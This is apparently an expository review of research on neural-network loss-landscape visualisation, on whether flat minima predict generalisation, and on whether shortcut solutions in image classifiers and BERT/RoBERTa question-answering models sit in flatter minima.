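Suppose another solution lies at distance D in a space of P dimensions. The squared components of this displacement along P perpendicular directions add up to D², and no direction is special to a random draw. A random direction therefore captures D²/P on average. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, give the general result: a random slice with d dimensions stays at an expected squared distance of

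D²(1 − d/P)

from the other solution. For a plane in a million dimensions, the closest point is typically 99.9999% as far away as the centre. If you drew a random plane through a shortcut solution, you would learn nothing about whether an intended solution was nearby.

Random planes also fail to show training paths, because of the same arithmetic. Li and colleagues had to magnify the axes enormously to see any movement, which then looked like a random walk. An older approach uses one axis from the starting point to the solution and one random axis, but this makes the path look almost straight.

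A slice that misses one particular solution may still reach others. Cheng and colleagues show that if the loss is curved in only k directions and flat in the rest, the number of dimensions a random slice needs to reach low loss depends on k, not on P. In the model of cows and grass, k is 1. A random line through the starting point (0, 0) almost always crosses the line of zero loss, w₁ + w₂ = 1, but it has no chance of crossing exactly at the intended solution (1, 0) or the shortcut (0, 1). Real networks have more than two steep directions, so a random plane through a high-loss point will usually miss the low-loss region entirely. A plot that shows no other valleys is therefore not evidence that none exist.

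### Lines between two minima

A plot along the line through two solutions always includes both, but the flatter one may not look flatter. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) studied this problem in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, measuring sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Their simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, which can have the same loss, (ab − 1)², as the two-weight relu network. At its solutions the largest eigenvalue equals the trace, so it is again 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Along the line between them, a = 1 + 9t and b = 1 − 0.9t, where t runs from 0 to 1, and the loss works out as

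65.61 · t²(1 − t)².

Swapping t and 1 − t leaves this formula unchanged, so the two minima look equally sharp. The same is true on the line between any two minima of this network, however much their largest eigenvalues differ. Along that line, ab is a quadratic function of t that equals 1 at both ends, so ab − 1 is a multiple of t(1 − t), which the swap also leaves unchanged.

With more layers, the two minima can look different, but the plot is still unreliable. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that if the line plot correctly shows some minimum as sharper than the flattest one, it would wrongly show another minimum as flatter than the flattest.

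They then tested six-layer ReLU networks trained to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. They trained four networks using SGD with large steps, which tends to find flat minima, and four using Adam with small steps, which can settle in sharp ones. The largest eigenvalue was about six times smaller for the SGD solutions, but the line plot made the SGD solution look sharper in all 16 pairs. Plots along each solution's steepest direction showed the correct order.

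But the largest eigenvalue itself changes under rescaling. Someone who wanted a measure that ignores rescaling would say that the line plot correctly shows (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) as equal. This objection is weaker against the six-layer experiment, because the line plots there completely reversed the order. That experiment still compares unnormalised sharpness, so it does not show which solution would look flatter in a filter-normalised slice.

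### Plots along Hessian directions

Böttcher and Wheeler propose replacing the two random directions with principal directions of the Hessian, usually those with the most positive and the most negative eigenvalues. If the centre is a saddle, this plane will show it.

The full Hessian of ResNet-56 would have about 730 billion entries, so they never compute it. Instead, they use a method that needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector v:

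1. Compute the gradient of the loss and take its dot product with v. Differentiating the result with respect to the parameters gives Hv, at a cost proportional to the number of parameters.
2. Use these products repeatedly to find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and its direction. Each multiplication stretches a vector most along this direction, and the Lanczos method, a standard algorithm, exploits this efficiently.
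3. Subtract that eigenvalue from all the others and repeat. For ResNet-56, subtracting 5,007.9 turns the most negative eigenvalue, −16.4, into −5,024.3, which now has the largest magnitude.
4. Add the subtracted value back, and plot the loss on the plane of the two directions.

In these plots, both ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121 appeared as saddles. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) also plots training runs on Hessian directions, on the grounds that the rescaling symmetry can make random planes uninformative about training. *Landscaper* (2026) samples the loss along more than two of the leading Hessian directions, then uses topological methods to summarise the shape of a landscape with too many dimensions to draw.

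Plots along Hessian directions also hide information, because they show only the extremes of curvature. Network A would have one very steep axis on such a plane, but you could not tell whether the other 999,998 directions were flat or nearly as steep. Two solutions could therefore look identical on their Hessian planes and have very different Hessian traces.

Hessian directions also do not solve the rescaling problem. Böttcher and Wheeler apply no filter normalisation to them, because the Hessian already accounts for how the network is parameterised. However, they acknowledge that changing the parameterisation can change the curvature. For example, Hessian plots would make the two-weight networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) look very different, although the networks are equivalent.

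The Hessian directions also describe the curvature only at the centre, and the steepest direction there may not be the steepest a short distance away. A Hessian plane is no more likely than a random one to pass through another specific solution.

### What a random slice can establish about one solution

Random slices can provide evidence for the following:

- The total curvature around the solution, measured by the Hessian trace or by its filter-normalised version. One slice may be enough if repeated draws look alike. Otherwise, researchers need to average many.
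- The solution's tolerance of random changes to its weights, over the whole range of the plot.
- The presence of negative curvature. If the plot curves downwards at the centre, at least one eigenvalue is negative and the point is not a minimum. One slice is enough to show this.

They cannot establish:

- How steep the steepest direction is. Networks A and B have the same average slice and differ a millionfold.
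- That the solution is a true minimum, unless its loss is already as low as the loss can go.
- Whether other solutions are nearby, or whether low-loss paths lead to them.
- Which cue the network relies on. In the model of cows and grass, the training loss around the shortcut and the intended solution was identical in every slice. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that the same can happen in linear networks of any depth. If the training inputs leave some directions of input space unused, minima that compute different functions can have exactly the same landscape around them.

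## Does flatness predict ordinary generalisation?

Among networks that people would actually use and that fit the same training data, there is mixed evidence that flatter ones do better on new examples from the same source. The result depends on how flatness is measured and which networks are compared. Many researchers have hoped that flatness would predict this, and the theoretical arguments for it are reasonable. The bad minima that researchers construct on purpose are also sharp.

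The answer also depends on whether flatness is meant to predict test error or the generalisation gap. Test error is the share of new examples a network gets wrong, and the gap is test error minus training error. Most of the theory concerns the gap, but a network that does badly on both training and new examples can have a small gap.

### Arguments for flat minima

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the case for flat minima by counting the bits needed to describe a network. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the loss stays low across an interval 0.5 wide, you only need to specify which of four intervals the weight is in, which takes 2 bits. If the loss stays low across an interval only 1/512 wide, you need to specify one of 1,024 intervals, which takes 10 bits. With a million such weights, describing the flat minimum takes 2 million bits and describing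 the sharp one takes 10 million.

At most 2ᵏ networks have a description of k bits, so few networks have short descriptions, and one that does is less likely to fit the training data by luck. This is a reason to prefer the flatter of two minima, but it doesn't guarantee that the flatter one generalises better. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes take only about 166,000 bits to write out, so even the 2-million-bit network could have memorised them.

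PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar intuition into a theorem. Choose a probability distribution P over parameter settings before seeing the data (the prior), and another distribution Q after training. Let R(θ) be the error rate on new examples and R̂(θ) the error rate on the m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a standard version of the bound gives

E_Q[R(θ)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(θ)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ).

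- E_Q[R(θ)] is the error rate on new examples, averaged over networks drawn at random from Q.
- E_Q[R̂(θ)] is the same average on the training examples.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.
- δ is the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails. It sits inside a logarithm, so it matters little.
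- Dividing by 2m makes the penalty shrink as the training set grows.

Flatness affects the bound through the width of Q. Let P be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around the starting weights θ₀, and let Q be the same noise around the trained weights θ*. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ* − θ₀‖² / 2σ², so the penalty shrinks as σ grows. Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that Q can have a large variance at a flat minimum while the training loss stays low, and this tightens the bound.

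For example, suppose training moves the weights a distance of 10 in total, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If the network tolerates noise of 0.1 on every weight, the square-root term is 0.22, so the noisy network's error rate on new examples is at most 22 percentage points above its training error. If it tolerates only 0.01, the term is 2.24. That guarantees nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. (Strictly, you have to fix σ before training or pay a small extra penalty for choosing it afterwards.)

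A sharp minimum lacks the bound's guarantee but may still generalise well. A quantity can also appear in a bound without predicting generalisation. One example is the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many labellings a type of network can fit. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that it typically correlates with generalisation in the wrong direction. The bound also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut solution can satisfy the bound.

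Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues popularised a simpler picture in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). The training loss and the test loss come from different samples, so their curves have similar shapes but slightly different positions. If the test curve is a copy of the training curve shifted by s, the test loss at the training minimum rises by about ½sᵀHs. In one dimension, a shift of 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.005 where the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 where it is 100. Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test performance, which fits this picture.

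### Minima built to fail

Networks trained with different batch sizes differ in test error by only a few percentage points. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) wanted a bigger difference, but ordinary training does not produce one. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, they trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisation methods, and every version generalised far better than a linear model that also fitted the training data perfectly. The linear model had about as many parameters as their ResNet-18, but its test accuracy was 49%, compared with 92% for the ResNet.

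So they trained networks to fail, using a "poisoned" loss:

(1 − β) · average of −log p over the training set + β · average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set.

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and the poison set is a separate collection of examples from the same source. The second part is small only when the network gets the poison examples wrong. The poison factor β sets the share of poisoned examples in each batch.

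On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one reached 28.2%. The two networks had the same architecture, starting weights and other training settings, and both classified every training image correctly. On random slices with filter normalisation, the poisoned minimum was much sharper. Huang and colleagues also measured how far they could move along each of 3,000 random directions before the loss passed 0.1. As they raised β, the test accuracy fell and these distances shrank.

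They estimated that the basins around good SVHN minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. Because the space has 270,000 dimensions, a basin needs to be only 9% wider in every direction to have that much more volume.

Huang and colleagues explain this in terms of margins. In a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, the ordinary network drew its class boundary well away from the training points. The poisoned network left many points on small "islands" or "peninsulas" of the right class, so a slight change to the weights moved the boundary across them. They also restarted poisoned training from every tenth epoch of an ordinary run on the same problem. Each time they found a nearby minimum with a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%, although the ordinary run ended at 98.5%. Bad minima are therefore nearby throughout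 training, but finding them takes a deliberate search.

This is good evidence that minima that generalise very badly are sharp. It is weaker evidence that bad generalisation makes them sharp, because the poisoned network must fit the training set and also misclassify many very similar images, which requires a more complicated decision boundary. Comparing networks with 97% and 28% test accuracy is also little help in choosing between two ordinary networks at 96% and 97%.

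### The rescaling objection and its replies

Dinh and colleagues objected that the usual measures of flatness can change even when the function a network computes does not. Rescaling the weights of the two-weight relu network made it fifty times as sharp without changing its outputs, and larger factors can make practically any minimum of a relu network arbitrarily sharp. Sharp minima, as measured by the Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue, can therefore generalise exactly as well as flat ones.

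One reply is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight. Kwon and colleagues (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, whose worst-case version is

the maximum of L(θ + δ) − L(θ), where each |δᵢ| is at most ρ|θᵢ|.

With ρ = 0.002, for example, each weight may change by up to 0.2%. The average-case version replaces the maximum with random noise of standard deviation ρ|θᵢ| on each weight. For small ρ it is approximately

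(ρ²/2) Σ θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

In the two-weight network with ab = 1, the sum is a²·2b² + b²·2a² = 4 at every solution. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs for any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the network's output unchanged. This includes rescaling a single relu unit, where filter normalisation cancels only part of the effect. They conclude that Dinh and colleagues' criticism does not apply to adaptive sharpness.

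Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the same idea for a single layer, usually the one that turns the network's final features into class scores. If w_s is row s of that layer's weights and H_{s,s'} is the block of second derivatives with respect to rows s and s', it equals

Σ ⟨w_s, w_s'⟩ · tr(H_{s,s'}),

summed over all pairs of rows. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies each dot product by c² and divides the second derivatives by c². Confusingly, a larger "relative flatness" means a sharper minimum.

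Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) reply differently in *Flatness After All?*. Rescaling leaves the training loss unchanged, but most networks train with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and rescaling can change that penalty. The penalty is proportional to a² + b². Among the equivalent copies with ab = 1, it is lowest at (1, 1), so training with weight decay favours that copy over the sharper ones.

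None of this removes a second kind of scale, the network's confidence. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, −log p, which keeps falling as the network assigns a higher probability p to answers it already gets right. For example, a model with one weight w and the loss ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) is correct for any positive w. Its curvature relative to the size of the weight, w² times the second derivative, is about 0.17 at w = 5 and 0.0045 at w = 10. Doubling the weight makes the solution look 37 times as flat without changing any decision. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing each network's class scores by their standard deviation, which removes this effect.

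### What the large comparisons found

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap. Sharpness correlated strongly with the gap, and this result became the main large-scale evidence for sharpness as a predictor.

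They scored predictors with Kendall's τ. To compute it, you take every pair of networks and check whether the sharper one also generalises worse. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the measure orders every pair correctly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means it orders every pair backwards.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that averages over many settings can hide failures. A measure might order networks correctly when batch size varies but wrongly when width varies, and still have a good average. If sharpness explains generalisation, it should predict it in each setting. The paper argues for judging measures by distributional robustness, meaning how well they do in their worst settings as well as on average.

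Andriushchenko and colleagues studied the question in larger and more recent networks. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well, although some sharp ones may too. They only compared networks with the same architecture and training set, so that every minimum in a comparison lay on the same loss surface. This should have made it easier to predict generalisation from sharpness than in the earlier studies.

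In one test, they used 56 vision transformers, image classifiers built on the architecture behind modern language models. The models had been trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with different amounts of weight decay, dropout, data augmentation and similar settings. Whether or not they normalised the class scores, the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was either close to zero or negative, meaning that sharper networks tended to make fewer mistakes.

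They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and BERT on MNLI, and trained other models from scratch on CIFAR-10. Across these experiments, sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. In several settings, sharper networks consistently had lower error on out-of-distribution data, which contradicts a common expectation that flat solutions should cope better when the data change.

Sharpness did vary with training settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient descent step. A one-dimensional loss ½λθ² gives a reason to expect this. A step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so training converges only if λ is below 2/η. Huang and Deng describe how, when gradient descent uses the full training set at each step, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a network tends to rise until it reaches this limit. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 200 to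 20.

Networks trained with larger steps will therefore tend to be flatter, whatever their test error. Flatness will look like a good predictor of generalisation in experiments where larger steps help and a bad one where they hurt. Andriushchenko and colleagues found both patterns. Step size may account for some of the earlier positive correlations, although these results do not show how much.

### Better networks in sharper minima

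Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that techniques such as data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of each image, often make the minimum sharper. These techniques reliably improve test accuracy, so you would expect them to flatten the minimum if flatness explained generalisation.

They trained each network ten times under six conditions, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orders for every condition. Two of their sharpness measures were relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow or shrink together. Both are designed to ignore rescaling between layers, and for both a higher number means sharper. These are four of the six conditions for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where SAM is a method that trains for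 low loss at nearby points as well:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest network had the worst test accuracy, and the pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and for other architectures, though the sharpest network was not always the best. With an extreme SAM setting, the generalisation gap was only 1.6 percentage points, but test accuracy dropped to 62.9%.

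Confidence probably accounts for part of this result. The baseline reached a training loss of about 0.0001, and on test images its confidence differed from its accuracy by 18.6 percentage points on average, against 1.4 for augmentation with SAM. As in the one-weight model, extreme confidence alone makes a cross-entropy minimum look flat, and neither measure in the table corrects for it. The augmented networks also no longer fit every training image. The experiment is still evidence against using these uncorrected measures to pick the better network, but it doesn't show that the augmented networks would be sharper at equal confidence.

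Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested the claim that sharpness is a sign of memorisation. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and repeated this with the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that sharp minima have boundaries close to the training points, but it also shows that such a boundary can be correct. However, each spacing gives a different training set with its own landscape, so the experiment compares different tasks and doesn't show whether the flatter of two solutions to the same task is likely to generalise better.

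Filter-normalised plots often showed a broader valley for the regularised networks, even when these networks were sharper by the invariant measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues trust the measures more, because a plot covers only two dimensions. The difference in scale may also matter, because a valley can be steep at the bottom and still wide higher up. Their plots extend to random changes as large as the weights themselves, while the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness use derivatives at the solution.

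### Which curvature should count?

A single number for flatness may fail because it counts the wrong directions. In the picture of shifted training and test curves, the extra test loss is

½ Σ λᵢsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the shift along the i-th principal direction of the Hessian. A large eigenvalue matters only if the test minimum has shifted along its direction.

In *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained small networks that generalised poorly, then continued training on the test data to find a nearby point with low test loss. The two points differed little along the steepest directions and more along the flatter ones. Moving the weights towards the second point along the steep directions barely changed the test loss, while moving them along flatter directions reduced it substantially. Solutions trained with small and large batches also differed little from each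 other in the steepest directions.

They attribute this to steep directions controlling broad, smooth features of the network's output, which the training and test data share. They conclude that the largest eigenvalue predicts training stability well but generalisation poorly. The networks were small, and one of the main tasks was fitting a curve in one dimension, so the finding may not carry over to large models.

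Shoham and colleagues replace the trace and the largest eigenvalue with a count of curved directions, the soft rank of the Hessian:

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ),

where γ is the strength of weight decay. A direction much steeper than γ adds nearly 1, and a direction much flatter than γ adds nearly 0.

Soft rank can reverse the usual ranking. The earlier networks A and B had equal traces, but all of A's curvature was in one direction, while B's was spread evenly over a million. A was far sharper by the largest eigenvalue. With γ = 0.001, equal to each of B's eigenvalues, A's soft rank is about 1 and B's is 500,000, so B is far sharper by this measure.

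The soft rank also deals with rescaling. As γ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary rank, which is the number of directions with any curvature. That number is 1 for every copy of the two-weight relu network with ab = 1.

Shoham and colleagues prove that, with many training examples, the expected gap between test and training loss is approximately the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. The proof assumes that the network is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and that its errors and uncertainty are unrelated to how its outputs respond to changes in the weights. For other networks, they multiply the soft rank by a factor that compares the size of the errors with the network's uncertainty. This factor can't be estimated from training data once a network overfits, because the network no longer makes errors on that data but still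 makes them on new data.

They then trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 images. From the training data alone, using the Fisher information matrix as a substitute for the Hessian, they obtained these correlations with the generalisation gap:

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
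| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The poor results for the trace and the largest eigenvalue agree with the doubts of Andriushchenko and colleagues. The soft rank result suggests that flatness might predict the gap if researchers measure it differently, but this needs testing under stricter conditions. The networks had training sets of different sizes, so they did not all share a loss surface. The soft rank's formula also includes the strength of weight decay, which varied between networks, so the measure contains direct information about how each network was trained. Nobody has shown that the soft rank predicts the gap for the large transformers on which adaptive sharpness failed.

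### A flat minimum that generalises badly

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) gives a mathematical counterexample to the weak hypothesis, that the flattest solutions generalise well. It uses convex losses, whose landscapes have no separate valleys, and a strict definition of flatness, in which the loss must be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

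Their construction builds on an older one. Take ten training examples, each a list of 1,024 random zeros and ones, and a model with one weight wᵢ for each position. The loss on an example z is

½ Σ zᵢwᵢ²,

so an example penalises a weight only if it has a one in that position. The chance that all ten examples have a zero in a given position is 1/1,024. With 1,024 positions, the chance of at least one such position is about 63%. The training data put no limit on the weight there. Setting it to 1 keeps the training loss at zero, but half of all new examples have a one in that position, and the average loss on new data is ¼.

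Schliserman and colleagues add one more weight, with a penalty on it in every example's loss, and change the formula so that the loss stays at zero until the weights have moved a distance ρ. The bad solution is now in a perfectly flat region. A point on the edge of the zero-loss region, where the extra weight equals ρ, is a sharp minimum because the loss rises as soon as that weight grows, but it has zero loss on all new data.

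Here the two minima make different predictions, and the flat one generalises worse. The rescaling argument could not show this, because Dinh and colleagues compared copies of the same function. Schliserman and colleagues also prove that methods designed to find flat minima can end up at solutions that generalise badly.

This example is a worst case, however. The number of weights must grow exponentially with the number of examples, so a training set of 100 would need about 10³⁰ weights. The same problem also has flat minima that generalise well, such as the one with every weight at zero. The result is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound. If ρ is ½, the weights can move a total distance of only ½ within the flat region, which amounts to noise of about 0.016 on each of 1,025 weights. With ten examples, the penalty in the bound is then about 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. Flatness alone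 does not ensure good generalisation in this example because there are so many weights and so little data.

### Does ordinary training look for flat minima?

Even if flatness helps networks generalise, it can only explain why ordinary networks do so if ordinary training finds flat minima. Many researchers believe that the random batches in stochastic gradient descent push the parameters out of narrow valleys and towards flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case in which this belief can be tested.

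Their model is a deep linear network, a stack of layers with no relu or similar function between them, and the labels contain random noise. Earlier work had shown that SGD with a small learning rate η behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) · the average squared size of the gradient on a random batch.

Among the many parameter settings that minimise L equally well, the second term favours those where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. The size of these fluctuations is related to the Hessian trace. Near a minimum, both add up how sensitive each output is to the weights, but the fluctuation size counts outputs with noisier labels more heavily.

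If every output has the same amount of label noise, the two quantities are proportional and SGD converges to the flattest minimum. If the noise is uneven, SGD reaches a solution with more curvature overall but less sensitivity in the noisy outputs. For a very deep network with two outputs, the paper's formula gives a trace about 3 times its lowest possible value when one output has ten times as much noise as the other and about 25 times when it has a hundred times as much, and this multiple has no upper limit.

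Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in small nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, which had sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven. In a linear network, switching from random batches to the full training set stopped the sharpening, which supports their explanation. They suggest that this effect may occur in language models, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

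Huang and Deng still conclude that SGD typically favours flat regions, but they now add that uneven label noise can make it favour sharper ones. The theory holds for small learning rates. Xu and colleagues did not study test error, so their result does not show whether the sharper solutions generalise worse. The mechanism also depends on errors that remain after training. If two solutions fit every label exactly, the gradient on every batch is zero at both, so this effect does not favour either one.

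## Do shortcut solutions sit in flatter minima?

Three studies have plotted the loss around networks that rely on different cues. In all three, the solution that was easier to learn looked flatter. None shows that shortcuts are flatter than intended solutions, because two compared cues neither of which was the intended one, and the third compared networks trained on different data. All three also judged flatness mostly by eye.

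### A training set where every cue works

Scimeca and colleagues wanted to know which cue a network picks when several work equally well. They built a diagonal training set, in which all the cues change together. Suppose every image labelled 1 shows a small red square, every image labelled 2 a medium-sized green triangle, and every image labelled 3 a large blue ellipse. A network can then reach zero loss by judging scale, colour or shape. The set is called diagonal because the training images fill only the diagonal of a grid with one cue along each axis.

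Off-diagonal images show which cue the network uses. For a small blue triangle, it will output 1 if it relies on scale, 2 if it relies on shape and 3 if it relies on colour. Scimeca and colleagues tested each network on every combination of cue values and counted how often its output matched the label for each cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because any two cues have the same label in a third of the combinations.

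The researchers took most of their images from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. They also used UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, with ten different sets of starting weights.

On DSprites, all three architectures strongly preferred colour, though ResNet20 relied on it less completely and also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Without colour as a cue, the networks preferred scale. On faces, they preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three fully explained the networks' accuracy on the diagonal images, so they had probably found another, unlabelled cue.

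### Slices around the image solutions

Ordinary training on the diagonal set nearly always produces a colour solution. To get solutions for the other cues too, Scimeca and colleagues trained one network per cue on all combinations of cue values, with labels that followed that cue alone. They then plotted the loss on the diagonal set over a random plane through each ResNet20 solution. A strength of this design is that the plots all show the same loss function around different points, because every cue gives the right labels on the diagonal set.

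The loss surface was flat and wide around the colour solution, and sharper and narrower around the orientation solution. On faces, the ethnicity solution looked only slightly flatter than the age solution.

In an appendix, Scimeca and colleagues measured flatness by taking 100 random steps of equal length from each solution and averaging the rise in loss. For short steps, this average is proportional to the Hessian trace. On DSprites, the loss rose fastest around the orientation solution, which agrees with the plots. On faces, the loss rose faster around the gender solution than around the age solution, even though the networks preferred gender to age. These are the study's only curvature measurements, and they support the link between preference and flatness on DSprites but partly contradict it on faces.

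### Basins and curves

Scimeca and colleagues also estimated the size of each solution's basin of attraction. They added a random displacement v to a solution, retrained the network from there for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and checked which cue it then used. A solution has a larger basin if a larger displacement is needed to make the network switch cues.

Networks displaced far from the colour solution still returned to colour, while networks displaced from the other three solutions drifted towards colour as the displacement grew. The colour basin was the largest, followed by shape, scale and orientation. For faces, the order was ethnicity, gender and age, but this ranking is less certain because the displaced networks had not settled on a clear cue after 50 epochs.

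Colour's large basin is nearly the same finding as the preference for colour. A large enough displacement wipes out what the network had learned, and retraining then resembles ordinary training, which finds colour anyway. The other three solutions are a better test because the same pull towards colour affects them all. The order of their basin sizes only partly matches the preferences. Shape had a larger basin than scale, but the networks preferred scale to shape. The displacement is also an absolute distance, which favours networks with larger weights.

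Another experiment joined pairs of solutions with curves of near-zero loss. Each curve had the form

(1 − t)²θ_p + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ_a,

where t runs from 0 to 1, θ_p relies on the preferred cue and θ_a on the other. The two ends stay fixed, and training adjusts only θ_m, which bends the curve, to keep the diagonal loss low along the way. No network can follow both cues on off-diagonal images, so the behaviour has to change somewhere along the curve.

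The cue the networks relied on usually changed once, and quickly. On the curve from colour to orientation, they relied on colour until close to the orientation end. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that colour solutions are more abundant. The result is suggestive, but length along one curve is a poor measure of volume in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Gradient descent also determined the curve's bend, and on the diagonal set it already favours colour.

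### How complex is each cue?

To explain the preferences, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces its labels. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they used the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that could learn the labels with under 1% training error. They argue that networks prefer simple cues because simple functions take up more of parameter space.

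| | Colour | Scale | Shape | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of preference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parameters needed | 1.2K | 4.6K | 17.6K | over 273K |
| Order of basin size | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The complexity estimates match the order of preference, but scale and shape swap places in the ranking by basin size. If abundance in parameter space explained the preferences and basin size measured abundance, all three rows should have the same order.

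The estimates are also coarse. Among the first three, each is nearly four times the one before, as happens when the width of every layer is doubled. A ResNet20 that starts with a single channel has about 1,200 parameters, so the figure for colour is probably the size of the smallest network they could try.

The orientation result matters more for the slices. None of the networks tested could fit the orientation labels, and 273K parameters is about the size of a standard ResNet20. If the slices used a network of that size, the orientation network probably hadn't fully learned its training labels. Its sharp valley might then be due to the incomplete fit as much as to the cue.

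### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, carried out a similar study with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models have the same architecture but start from different pretrained weights. In extractive question answering, the model has to mark the answer to a question in a passage. Shinoda and colleagues examined three shortcuts for this task:

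- Position: look for the answer in the first sentence.
- Word matching: look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: pick the only name, date or other entity of the kind the question asks for.

They examined two more shortcuts for multiple-choice questions. One is to pick options that contain a word associated with correct answers, such as "and" in the RACE dataset. The other is to pick the option whose words overlap most with the passage and question.

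They trained each model on examples that every shortcut for its task could solve, then tested it on examples that only one could solve. On both extractive datasets, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, both models did best on examples that only the position shortcut could solve. On both multiple-choice datasets, RACE and ReClor, the models preferred the overlap shortcut early in training but ended up preferring the associated-word shortcut. Models trained this way also did better than expected on examples where only word or type matching worked, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

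Shinoda and colleagues trained separate models for each shortcut, using examples that only that shortcut could solve. They then plotted each model's loss on examples that every shortcut could solve, over a plane spanned by two random directions. Models that used the preferred shortcuts tended to lie in "flatter and deeper loss surfaces", and ranking the shortcuts by flatness gave roughly the same order as ranking them by preference. But a random ranking would match the order of preference one time in six with three shortcuts, and half the time with two.

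They also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn, using its minimum description length. Imagine sending someone the correct answers to a set of questions they already have, using as few bits as possible. You send the answers in portions. After each portion, both of you train the same model on everything sent so far and use it to predict the next portion. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is small if the model learns the rule quickly. These are the totals in thousands of bits, averaged over five runs:

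| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Associated word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Associated word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
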